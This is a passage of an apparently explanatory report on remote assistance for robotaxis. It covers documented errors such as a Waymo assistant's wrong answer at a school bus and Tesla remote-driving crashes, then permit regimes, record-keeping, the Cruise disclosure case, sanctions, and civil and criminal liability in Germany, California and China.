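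Markey's office regards the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, but more so when an assistant confirms what the sensors have picked up than when an assistant suggests a path. The car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect. Waymo's letter refers to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. In the bus case, the car sent its question so that a human could confirm what the sensors had picked up. The street ahead was clear, so there was no obstacle to make the car reject the answer.

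The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity, since a wrong "No" could have killed a child and a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. A sensible design would make "No" harder to give, for instance by requiring a second assistant to confirm it or by keeping the car stopped for as long as it detects a stop arm.

It isn't clear that anything like that has changed. Waymo told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 cars for a software update, after reports that its cars were passing school buses, but that was a month before the assistant's answer. Waymo's policy on mistakes requires that the assistant lose certification, but the NTSB's account doesn't record whether that happened. Another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. As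 of its March account, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the January incident.

Remote assistants have also been useful after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student who was on foot. The student reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an assistant, again in Novi, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Remote assistance could not have prevented the collision, because the car had to brake before anyone in Michigan could have looked at an image.

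The best-documented case of remote assistants answering late is the San Francisco power cut, when 829 cars were operating in the affected area, according to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator. The answers were late because there were too few assistants, so the case is little help in judging how quickly one person can decide.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote employee was driving. None caused serious damage, but they are the clearest public record of what can go wrong when somebody steers a robotaxi from a desk. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them from Tesla's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration:

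- **Austin, July 2025:** The car would not move forward, so the safety monitor aboard asked for help. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, went up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
- **Austin, January 2026:** The monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour.
- **Houston, May 2026:** The car had stopped in a dead-end street and needed help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope, and the operator hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" at 2 miles per hour.

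Neither of the Austin cars had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both crashed even though an employee was aboard.

Tesla did not specify in its descriptions what the operators could see. The word "hidden" suggests that the stump did not show up on the screen, though grass might also have concealed it from a driver in the car. A fence and a barricade are easier to see. Delay may have contributed, but Tesla did not give Markey's office any figures for it.

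The main change afterwards was that Tesla disclosed more. It had kept the descriptions in its crash reports confidential until May 2026, when it released all 17. In its report on the Houston crash, Tesla formally listed a remote operator as the driver for the first time. Electrek mentions no change in how the operators work.

After the two Austin crashes, Tesla told Markey that the rules require remote driving to start from a standstill and stay within 10 miles per hour. Both Austin cars were going slower than that when they hit something, so a speed limit may not make remote drivers' mistakes rarer. It is still worth having because it makes those mistakes less harmful, since a car that hits a fence at 8 miles per hour might otherwise have hit it at 30.

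Three of Tesla's 22 crash reports involved remote driving, although Tesla says that its operators take control only in rare cases. This suggests that remote driving is riskier per mile than the car's own driving. However, operators take over only after the car has got stuck, so they drive the hardest few metres of the journey. Crash reports also leave out successful interventions, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how risky remote driving is without knowing how often operators succeed.

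### What experiments and company records leave out

People in a simulator know that a request is coming and that nobody will die if they make a mistake. Colley and colleagues' participants were 24 years old on average, had no experience of the work and played video games about 13 hours a week. Their sessions lasted about 80 minutes, and the researchers deliberately included no delay. Experienced assistants might do better than they did, but might also do worse at four in the morning after six uneventful hours.

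Tests with real vehicles also have limits. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, the other vehicles near the course were parked, the weather was similar for all participants, and each finished in about 45 minutes. These conditions make it easier to compare displays, but the test cannot show how a remote driver copes with rain or with a pedestrian who changes his mind.

Experiments are also far too small to reveal rare mistakes. Colley and colleagues' 23 participants handled 690 requests in total. If assistants made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases, an experiment of that size would most likely contain none. At that rate, the roughly 160,000 stops that Waymo's remote team handled in California in the third quarter of 2026 would include about 16.

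Only the companies have enough records to measure such a rate. They log their assistants' actions, and several review samples for errors. May Mobility also records its assistants' screens and keeps a database of their interactions, which it searches for cases they could have handled better. But when Markey asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential. Motional reported none. Tesla's published letter does not answer the question, although two Tesla operators had crashed cars by then.

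Outsiders therefore learn of a mistake mainly when it causes a crash or when somebody else records it. The Austin school bus, for example, had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. If an assistant wrongly tells a car it may cross a solid line on an empty street, there will probably be no evidence outside the company.

### Which legal requirements the evidence supports

Germany's 0.2-second limit on delay in remote driving has the best support. It is at the lower end of the range in which people in the robot experiment began to drive noticeably worse. But Germany counts the delay only until the command reaches the steering or the brakes, which leaves out the time the steering takes to respond. In the 5G test, that response time was part of a lag of up to three quarters of a second. A limit that covered the delay until the wheels turned would protect people better. Germany's rule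 that a remote driver may control only one vehicle at a time also looks sound, since even people who did not have to steer found a second car a considerable burden.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced standards on delay in remote assistance, but these have much less basis, since any number would be a guess. The school bus case also does not support requiring assistants to be in the United States, because the assistant who gave the wrong answer was already there.

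China's ratio of one officer to three taxis is within the range that novices could manage in a simulator. But companies may struggle to meet the Chinese duty to monitor vehicles and correct irregular behaviour if they rely on people to spot problems by eye. Software that compares each car's route and speed with the expected ones would probably catch more errors than an officer at the end of a night shift.

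The German requirement that a car refuse a dangerous manoeuvre remains valuable, but the Austin case weakens the assumption that this check makes bad advice harmless. The check works when the car can detect the danger itself. When the car is unsure of a fact and the remote assistant supplies it, safety may depend on the assistant alone. The law should treat that answer as a safety decision, even if the company calls it advice.

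The rules on qualifications remain largely untested. People with the technical background that German law requires have done well in simulator trials, even when distracted by a second task, but the trials don't show that an experienced bus driver would do worse. Researchers could easily test this by having engineers and dispatchers handle the same requests. The experiments are also too short to show how long a shift should be, including whether Congress should limit assistants to 11 hours or allow the 12 that Aurora uses now.

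Regulators could find out more by testing assistants at work. At airports, software inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and supervisors record who misses them. A control room could do the same with recorded requests, including some with a proposed path that a careful person would reject. No car would act on the answers, but the assistants would not know which requests were tests. If every company had to use the same set of requests, regulators could compare error rates measured while assistants were as bored, tired or rushed as usual.

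## Permits, records and sanctions

Companies answer a regulator's questions about their remote staff mainly because they need its permission to operate. In Germany, a robotaxi company needs one approval for its cars and another for the streets they use, and the authority must withdraw the second if the company can no longer supervise the cars. California grants permits in three stages and can restrict one within days. Chinese cities admit companies to pilot zones, where the cars send data to the authorities in real time. The records a company must keep by law determine how much a regulator can find out without relying on the company. Relying on the company became a serious problem in California in October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise gave officials an incomplete account of a crash.

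### Two approvals in Germany

If a company wants to run 50 robotaxis in a German town, the cars need either an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority or an EU type approval for fully automated vehicles, according to the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text of the Road Traffic Act (StVG).

For the German permit, the manufacturer submits documents including an operating manual, safety and cybersecurity plans, and a catalogue of test scenarios. The authority checks the cybersecurity measures on a car the manufacturer provides free of charge, and can later demand access to the software and algorithms. Under the AFGBV, the manufacturer needs approval before putting any change to the car into use. If this covers every software update, as the wording suggests, it would also delay useful ones, such as the update Waymo wrote after the San Francisco power cut to make its cars send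 fewer requests.

The company, as keeper, then applies for approval of its operating area with a digital map and a description of the service. It must prove that supervision works there at all times. For the staff and equipment, it only has to submit a declaration and the supervisor's personal records. The authority may ask for more, and a careful official would probably want to see the shift plan.

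The authority consults the municipality before it decides, and the federal motorway company handles stretches of autobahn. The approval can temporarily ban carrying passengers or goods at first, which would let control room staff practise with real requests while the cars are empty.

Finally, the company registers and insures the cars, and the registration document records the approved area. After that, somebody must take each car for a short test drive every morning and check its brakes, steering and sensors, among other things. Each car also needs a full inspection every 90 days. The ordinance sets no comparable timetable for inspecting the control room, but the authority may inspect it at any time.

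### Losing a German approval

Section 10 of the AFGBV gives the authority no choice but to withdraw the permit when the company can no longer ensure supervision. The authority may suspend the permit only when the problem is the road infrastructure, for instance because of long roadworks.

This is harsh on a small operator. Suppose its only qualified engineer resigns and the replacement starts ten days later. The company could park its cars until then without endangering anyone, yet on a literal reading the authority would have to withdraw the approval and the company would have to apply again. In practice, an authority would probably wait for the new engineer's papers. But an official whose only sanction is drastic may also be slow to look for problems.

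A company can challenge the withdrawal, but it may not run the cars in the meantime. In German administrative law, an objection or lawsuit normally suspends a decision until the case is over, but the StVG makes an exception for both driverless approvals because a court case could otherwise keep unsupervised cars on the road for months. The company can still ask a court for interim relief. It must also take the cars off the register if it has no approved area.

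The Federal Motor Transport Authority can suspend a vehicle permit while it investigates. It must withdraw the permit if the manufacturer made false or incomplete declarations in its application, falsified test results or withheld data that mattered to the decision. Another ground for withdrawal is that the authority cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. No car could meet that standard if it were read literally, so officials will have to read it as meaning an unusual danger.

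### California's three permits

In California, the same company would need a permit to test with a driver aboard, then one to test without a driver, and then one to deploy. Mishra (2026) reports that the company must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy lorries. It may not charge passengers during either phase, but members of the public may ride for free.

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's large California fleet took less than four hours on average to cover 50,000 miles. At Waymo's rate of 4.9 remotely assisted stops per 1,000 miles, a phase of that length would include about 245 such stops. A new company's cars would probably need help more often, but its control room would still start regular service with fairly little experience, and almost certainly none of a city-wide power cut.

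The company must submit a year of crash reports, braking events and immobilisations with its application for deployment. The California DMV defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A stop doesn't count if a remote assistant gets the car moving again without driving it, however long it blocked the lane. So if the robotaxi waits 20 minutes behind the lorry for an assistant's approval and then drives on, the company does not report the stop as an immobilisation.

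### Remote operations in the safety case

A company applying for any of the three permits must describe its safety case. For driverless testing and deployment, the description must cover remote operations, including what triggers requests, the response times, the average and maximum delay, and staff training. The company must also describe the data on the assistant's screen, how they help the assistant understand the situation, and the tests it used to check that its operations cope with the delay.

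The company has to justify anything it leaves out. The safety case also covers incidents, including how the company rehearses its response and looks for the root cause afterwards.

The definition sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company that reported a maximum delay of two seconds and an average response time of five minutes would have met its duty to describe them. The department would then have to decide whether the system is acceptably safe, with help from outside experts if necessary. This is a reasonable way to regulate a technology that differs so much from company to company, but it relies on officials being able to recognize a weak argument even when it is well presented.

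The most important omission from the required description is how often assistants are wrong. The description covers how fast they answer and what they look at, but it would not have shown how common answers like the one in the Austin school bus case were. The department could fix this by asking for the error rates that companies already calculate from their own reviews.

### The utilities commission's separate permit

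To charge for rides, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates it as a passenger carrier. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's draft of 4 September, describes this system and proposes changes to it. Companies that charge for driverless rides must have a passenger safety plan, and must update it and seek approval again before expanding into new areas or conditions.

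Approval can take more than six months, even for a company with years of driverless service. CPUC (2026) records that Waymo filed a request on 28 January, supplemented it on 15 May and received staff approval on 14 August.

If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the commission's authorisation lapses automatically until the DMV reinstates the permit. A 2018 decision then requires the commission to find that resuming service is safe, but a 2020 decision on deployment doesn't mention such a finding. Waymo wanted the commission's staff to handle reinstatements, but San Francisco's airport and transport agency thought staff should do so only for pilot services with a driver aboard, and only if the suspension didn't involve safety or misleading customers or the commission.

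Baker largely sided with Waymo. Under the draft, staff could reinstate a company once it showed that the cause of the suspension was resolved, and could refer difficult cases to the commissioners. The draft has no special provision for companies that misled a regulator. It would also let driverless pilot services carry passengers at airports, with the airport's written permission and a safety plan that covers the risks there.

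The commission could vote on the draft from 8 October onward. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports a 5–0 vote to allow robotaxi service at airports. The reinstatement procedure may have passed in the same vote, because Baker's draft included both.

The commission also collects data, and in November 2024 CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded what companies must report. Companies' filings to the commission partly make up for the DMV's narrow definition of an immobilisation, because they include cars that an assistant got moving again.

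### Pilot zones and a national standard in China

In China, a company usually deals with city officials first. Under national rules from 2021, the company tests its cars on a closed course and then on public roads with safety staff aboard. Before a car may carry passengers in a demonstration service, it must have driven at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres on the roads concerned, without breaking a traffic law or causing a crash. City officials then decide when the company may charge fares and when the safety officer may leave the car.

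A national pilot programme has also been running since November 2023. A carmaker and an operator apply together for approval of a model on named roads in a particular city. The first two models approved, in December 2025, were Level 3 cars, which still need a driver.

The transport guidelines that CSET translated require driverless taxis to send key operating data to the company and the authorities in real time. An official in Wuhan who was monitoring the data could therefore see that 100 cars had stopped without waiting for the company to report it. On the evening of the Apollo Go stoppage, the police learned of it from calls by the public.

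A mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems was going through approval in 2026. Once it is in force, manufacturers will have to meet it for any model they sell in China, whereas a pilot permit covers only one city. The standard applies to vehicles, so the guidelines and the cities will presumably still set the ratio of one officer to three taxis.

China's sanctions can be broad. The freeze on new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage also penalised companies whose cars had kept driving.

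### What the records contain about a human decision

If a remote supervisor approves a path round a lorry and the car scrapes a cyclist on the way, an investigator will want to know who approved the manoeuvre, when, and what they could see.

In Germany, section 1g of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) requires the vehicle's keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including the number and times of approved manoeuvres, the delay on the connection, and all commands and information sent to the car from outside. The keeper must store this data whenever the supervisor intervenes, after crashes and near misses, when the car swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, and when something disrupts the service. An investigator could therefore establish when an approval reached the car and how fast the car then drove.

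The 13 kinds of data do not include the name of the helper who clicked "approve". The authorities can get the appointed technical supervisor's name from the keeper, but that person may be the engineer in charge rather than the helper. To find the helper, the investigator would have to compare the time of the approval with the staff rota or the control room's login records.

The Act's list doesn't include camera images either. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the supervisor overlooked the cyclist or never had a chance to see him. The supervisor's own record of the stop doesn't have to explain why she thought the way round was safe. The list covers approvals but not refusals, so it would be hard to tell from these data whether a supervisor ever rejects a proposal. If the keeper also had to record when each proposal appeared on the screen, it would be easy to spot a supervisor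 who approves every one within a second.

California requires less. The DMV's deployment rules define a recorder that stores the condition of the car's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. If a remote assistant gives bad advice a minute before the crash, the recording starts after the advice was given. The section on remote assistants doesn't require a log of their answers, although an investigator can ask for the logs that companies keep anyway.

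The Chinese guidelines require the most video. A car must save data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or a failure of the driving system, including video from all around the car and any remote control commands it received. The video shows what was on the street, but not necessarily what was on the officer's screen.

| | Germany | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's decision | Times of approvals; all outside commands and information | No log of answers in the section on assistants | Remote control commands |
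| The person's identity | Supervisor's name, on request | Company's list of assistants and their certifications | Not among the recorded data |
| What was visible | No images in the Act's list | General description in the safety case | Video from around the car |
| When the car or keeper must save data | Interventions, crashes, near misses, swerves, disruptions | 30 seconds before a collision | At least 90 seconds before a crash or failure |
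| How the authority gets data | On request | Applications, reports and requests | Key data in real time |

Germany's inclusion of near misses is particularly useful. If a car detected that it had nearly hit someone, a German authority could demand the kind of details that Waymo and May Mobility kept confidential when Senator Markey asked for them.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Baker notes that the utilities commission had authorised Cruise's service on 10 August, less than eight weeks earlier.

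Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the DMV, the officials saw only the part up to the car's first stop, and nobody told them that it had moved again. They learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown them everything.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the employees had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing all of it. The employees knew about the dragging but decided not to mention it, and relied on the officials to notice it in the video.

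On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal vehicle safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false crash report. These sums were small for a company spending well over a billion dollars a year, and losing the permits did it far more harm. Cruise never again carried the public without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

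The case, often told as a story about dishonesty, also exposes a weakness in the procedure. For ten days, the department's knowledge of a serious crash depended on a video call and on what a few employees chose to mention. The data that Germany requires, which include the car's position and speed, would have shown that it drove on after the impact, but officials needed the video to learn that a woman was underneath it.

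German law is also weaker on this point than it looks. The authority must withdraw a permit if the manufacturer made false or incomplete declarations in its application, but this duty doesn't cover what the manufacturer tells officials after a crash. If a manufacturer misled officials about a crash, as Cruise did, the authority would have to rely on another ground, most likely the danger to the public.

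California's 2026 regulations seem to reflect the case. The department can now send a company a notice asking for preliminary information about an incident, and then a fuller request. The definition of an imminent hazard covers conditions likely to make a severe injury worse, as happened when the car pulled over. Remote staff must also be able to keep a stopped car where it is.

### Sanctions short of a suspension

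A regulator that can only suspend a permit must either tolerate a problem or shut down a service. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed. Under the new rules, the department can order such a cut itself. According to Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*, it can limit a company's routes or fleet size as well as suspend or revoke its permit.

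In November 2026, the department used this approach against Waymo. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another seemed to try to get around a police traffic break. Waymo cars had also entered construction zones in May, and restrictions and corrective measures followed. The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The order covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so the company can't prove the fix works by testing driverless cars on the freeway.

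Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt near the construction site and no car hit anything. Waymo also restricted its freeway service in other markets while it reviewed its performance. The DMV's order seems proportionate because it keeps the cars away from roadworkers on fast roads while allowing robotaxis on city streets. The order is also not a suspension, so the utilities commission's permit presumably remains in force.

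More remote assistants would probably not have prevented these incidents, because nothing prompts a car to request help when it fails to recognise a closure. Such errors appear in the regulator's records only when someone on the road reports them, as highway workers and police officers can.

Starting in 2028, a new California law, SB 1246, will allow fines of up to $10,000 when a company's car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also requires companies to provide stronger operator support. The fine may be useful even though a large company can easily afford it, because it lets local officials punish a single obstruction without waiting for the DMV to find a pattern.

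### Whether federal law would displace the states' conditions

Action by Congress could affect all of California's conditions. The main proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen the federal vehicle safety agency, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

Federal standards would probably displace some state conditions even without a special clause, because existing law bars states from enforcing a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. States have traditionally set traffic rules and decided who may drive and which companies may carry passengers. An earlier SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017 but the Senate did not, divided authority in roughly the same way. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction and performance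 of automated vehicles, while leaving them licensing, insurance and traffic law.

If Congress keeps to that division, California could probably still require permits for remote drivers, training for assistants and a separate licence for carrying passengers. It would be more likely to lose its rules about the car itself, such as the requirement for a 30-second recorder. The separate House bill on driverless lorries would go further into matters left to the states, because it regulates where remote staff work and what licences they hold.

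The safety case would be the hardest part to divide. The maximum delay between car and assistant depends on the car's equipment, the mobile network and the location of the control room. A manufacturer could argue that this delay is a matter of vehicle performance, while California could argue that it concerns how a company runs its service. A court will have to decide the question unless Congress settles it in the text.

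## Who is liable when supervision fails

If a remote supervisor approves a manoeuvre and somebody gets hurt, the supervisor is unlikely to have to pay compensation. In Germany, the keeper's insurer compensates the victim even if nobody was careless. In Shenzhen, the car's owner or manager pays what insurance doesn't cover and may then recover the money from the manufacturer. Criminal cases are different because prosecutors usually look for an individual who did something wrong, and the supervisor may be the easiest one to find. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the only person convicted was the employee sitting in the car.

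Suppose the robotaxi behind the lorry proposes its path over the solid line and the woman in the control room approves it. She misses an oncoming cyclist, who is visible but small in the camera images, and the car's sensors don't detect him either. The car pulls out and knocks him down. He breaks a leg, his bicycle is wrecked and he can't work for three months. Somebody has to compensate him. The police may also want to penalise a traffic violation, and a prosecutor may consider whether anyone committed a crime. A different person or company can be held responsible in each of these procedures.

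### The cyclist's claim in Germany

In Germany, the cyclist would first claim against the keeper. Section 7 of the StVG (Bundesministerium der Justiz) makes the keeper of a motor vehicle pay for any death, injury or damage that its operation causes. The cyclist doesn't have to prove that the company, the supervisor or the software did anything wrong. The keeper avoids liability only if force majeure caused the accident. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), the parliament's research service, a fault in the car's automation generally doesn't count as force majeure, because it is part of the risk of running the car.

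This rule is much older than driverless cars, and the legislature needed to change little in it to cover them. The rule normally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour, but a slow driverless shuttle doesn't get the exemption while it is driving itself. A company that carries paying passengers cannot exclude or limit its liability for their injuries in its terms of service. The rule does not protect people who work on the car's operation, so an employee hit by the car while retrieving it would need a different legal basis for her claim.

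The cyclist can claim his medical costs, his lost earnings and compensation for pain. A court would reduce the sum if he had been careless, for instance by riding in the dark without lights. He must report the accident to the keeper within two months of learning about the damage and who is liable, or he normally loses his claim under the Act. If he needs the car's stored data for his claim, including the time of the approval, he can demand it from the keeper. The lorry's keeper may also owe him money, since the lorry was blocking the lane. The two keepers would then divide the cost according to how far each vehicle caused the accident.

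In practice, a victim would probably deal with an insurer. Every car in Germany must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurance company, which has to pay even if the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer are still disputing who was at fault.

The Act caps the keeper's no-fault liability. For a driverless car, the limit is €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage, twice the limits for an ordinary car. If the injury claims came to €12.5 million, each victim would get 80% of what they were owed. For paid passenger services, the limit for deaths and injuries rises by €600,000 for each passenger killed or injured beyond the eighth. Claims could reach these limits if a driverless bus ran into a crowd. The victims could then sue whoever was at fault for negligence under the general law, where the caps don't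 apply.

### What the supervisor would have to pay

Section 18 of Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG) presumes that a human driver who hits a cyclist was at fault unless she proves that she was careful. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that this presumption does not apply to the technical supervisor. She is liable only under section 823 of the Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful harm, if she breached her supervisory duties negligently or intentionally, and the cyclist would have to prove this.

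The images showed the cyclist, so he has a reasonable case that she should not have approved the manoeuvre. If the lorry had hidden him, she would probably not be negligent, unless it hid so much of the road that she should have refused to approve anything. A court would need to see the images to decide between these possibilities, but the Act does not require the keeper to store them.

German remote drivers are in a weaker position because the remote-driving ordinance treats them as the driver. They probably have to rebut the presumption of fault, like any other driver. If the woman had steered the car into the cyclist herself, she would have had to explain why she didn't see him.

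Even if the cyclist could prove negligence, he would have little reason to sue the technical supervisor, because the insurer already owes him the money. The government's 2021 bill, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Insurance law aspects of autonomously driven vehicles*, requires the keeper to take out and maintain liability insurance for her as well. The quoted wording does not mention her helpers, who may well be the people approving manoeuvres, so a careful keeper would have the policy name them.

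The keeper is also liable for the fault of anyone it entrusts with the supervision, according to the Act's official reasoning as described in the German law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). If the keeper tried to recover the damages from the supervisor, German labour law would limit the amount. Courts let an employer recover nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually the full loss only for gross negligence or intent. A supervisor who overlooks a small figure in one of several hundred images she views that day would probably pay little or nothing.

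### What the manufacturer would have to pay

The cyclist could also sue the manufacturer, arguing that the car was defective because it carried out a manoeuvre that endangered people. A car must not do this even with the supervisor's approval.

Lawyers long disputed whether software was a product under Germany's 1989 product liability act. A new act settles the question by covering apps, other software and AI systems, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. The Bundestag passed it in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and it takes effect on 9 December. PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) notes that the bill applies only to products placed on the market from that date, so a car sold in November remains under the old act.

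Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill that became the new act, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a defect and somebody else's act together cause the harm. In the cyclist's case, the manufacturer therefore couldn't tell him to collect half his money from the supervisor because she had approved the path. Both would owe him the full amount, and he could claim it from either. They would then divide the cost between themselves according to how far each had caused the harm.

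The bill also extends the manufacturer's liability beyond the day of sale. A manufacturer that can still update a product legally remains in control of it, so it is liable if an update introduces a defect two years later, or if it fails to supply an update that safety requires. A digital service counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, so the software on the supervisor's screen might well qualify. If that software shrank the image so much that nobody could have made out the cyclist, the cyclist could claim that the screen was defective.

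The new act also has gaps. The manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The act doesn't cover damage to property that the owner uses exclusively for work, so a courier would have to claim from the keeper for damage to a bicycle used only for deliveries. The manufacturer's liability has no upper limit, however, according to *Product liability extended*, a summary by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK).

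In most cases the keeper's insurer will pay first and then try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such attempts are slow and often fail, because software errors are hard to prove and the insurer has limited access to the data. The new rules on evidence may help, since they let courts order disclosure and presume a defect in some circumstances. If recovery still fails, the keeper bears the cost through its premiums, and the manufacturer has less reason to fix the software. This matters most for a bus company that buys its cars from another company, and less for a robotaxi company that develops its own driving system, since any claim would largely be against itself.

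All this is untested in regular service. On 27 April 2026, the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit.

### Fines and criminal charges in Germany

Insurance covers the cyclist's compensation, but not the supervisor's criminal liability. German law punishes negligent bodily injury with up to three years in prison or a fine, and negligent killing with up to five. A prosecutor would have to prove that the supervisor could and should have seen the cyclist. If a helper approved the manoeuvre, the engineer named in the keeper's application would be guilty only if she had been careless herself, for instance by letting an untrained person make the decision.

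Under German criminal law, only a natural person can be guilty of a crime, not a company, though an authority can fine a company if one of its managers committed an offence or failed to supervise the staff properly. One of the engineers who wrote the perception software may have made the mistake that caused the sensors' failure, but a prosecutor would have to find out which of several hundred it was and show that they could have foreseen this crash. The supervisor is much easier to identify because the stored data include the time of her approval.

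Ordinary traffic fines are harder to assign, because fines for bad driving are meant for drivers and the robotaxi has no driver. If it crossed a solid line without requesting human approval and hit no one, the authorities could still look for a breach of the keeper's own duties or reconsider the permits.

### California's notice of noncompliance

California had the same difficulty. The Miami Herald (2026), in a story from the Los Angeles Times, reported that driverless cars had broken traffic rules and, unlike human drivers, "gotten away with it". Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed police to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer.

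A notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance must state the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's number plate, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*. The notice applies only while the car's self-driving technology is engaged. Under the procedure in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, and leaves it in the car where the company keeps the registration papers. The officer can instead hand it to a company employee who has come to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address.

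The company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review. An officer can do this when the car's behaviour seemed to create a danger or a risk of injury. A company that misses these deadlines may have its driverless permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

Unlike with an ordinary fine, there is no set amount to pay, no hearing in traffic court and no driving licence to put points on. The notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute that the violation happened. An earlier version of the bill, quoted in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, was closer to a normal ticket and would have required the manufacturer "to be cited for the violation". The final law replaced the citation with a report to the regulator.

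Critics complained that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, according to the trade magazine Land Line. The bill's sponsor, Phil Ting, replied that with enough data the department could track safety and adjust permits. His approach seems sensible, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to Waymo, whereas losing access to the freeways in November 2026 restricted its service across the state. But notices work only if officials look for patterns in them and adjust permits in response. A company that can receive a hundred notices for the same illegal turn with no change to its permit is effectively allowed to keep making that turn.

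The cyclist's crash might not produce a notice. The law lets an officer issue one "upon observing" an alleged violation, and the police will probably arrive after the car has stopped. An officer who reads the law strictly would write an ordinary crash report instead. A notice also doesn't have to state whether a remote assistant had advised the car, so the department would have to ask the company whether a person or the software made the mistake.

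The cyclist gets no money from a notice. California has no equivalent of the German rule that makes a car's keeper liable without fault, so he would have to prove that somebody was negligent or that the car was defective. If the assistant was negligent, her employer normally has to pay. A company whose assistants work for a contractor might dispute this, although Waymo would struggle to because it supervises its contractors' staff itself. The cyclist could collect his medical bills and lost earnings in full from any one of those responsible, but each would owe only their own share of the compensation for pain. Companies must show that they can pay up to $5 million in claims before they put driverless cars on the road.

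A criminal charge against the assistant is unlikely, since she didn't drive the car and overlooking someone in an image is usually only ordinary carelessness. If the cyclist had died, a prosecutor would have to prove a much more serious failure, such as approving the path without looking at the screen. The company could also be charged, unlike in Germany. In 2020, the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire.

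### Shenzhen and Beijing

In China, compulsory insurance pays first, up to 180,000 yuan (about $25,000) for death or disability but only 18,000 yuan for medical treatment, so a badly broken leg could quickly use up the medical part. Then the company's additional insurance pays. Under national traffic law, the car's side pays the remainder unless the cyclist or pedestrian was at fault, and it can owe up to 10% even if it was blameless.

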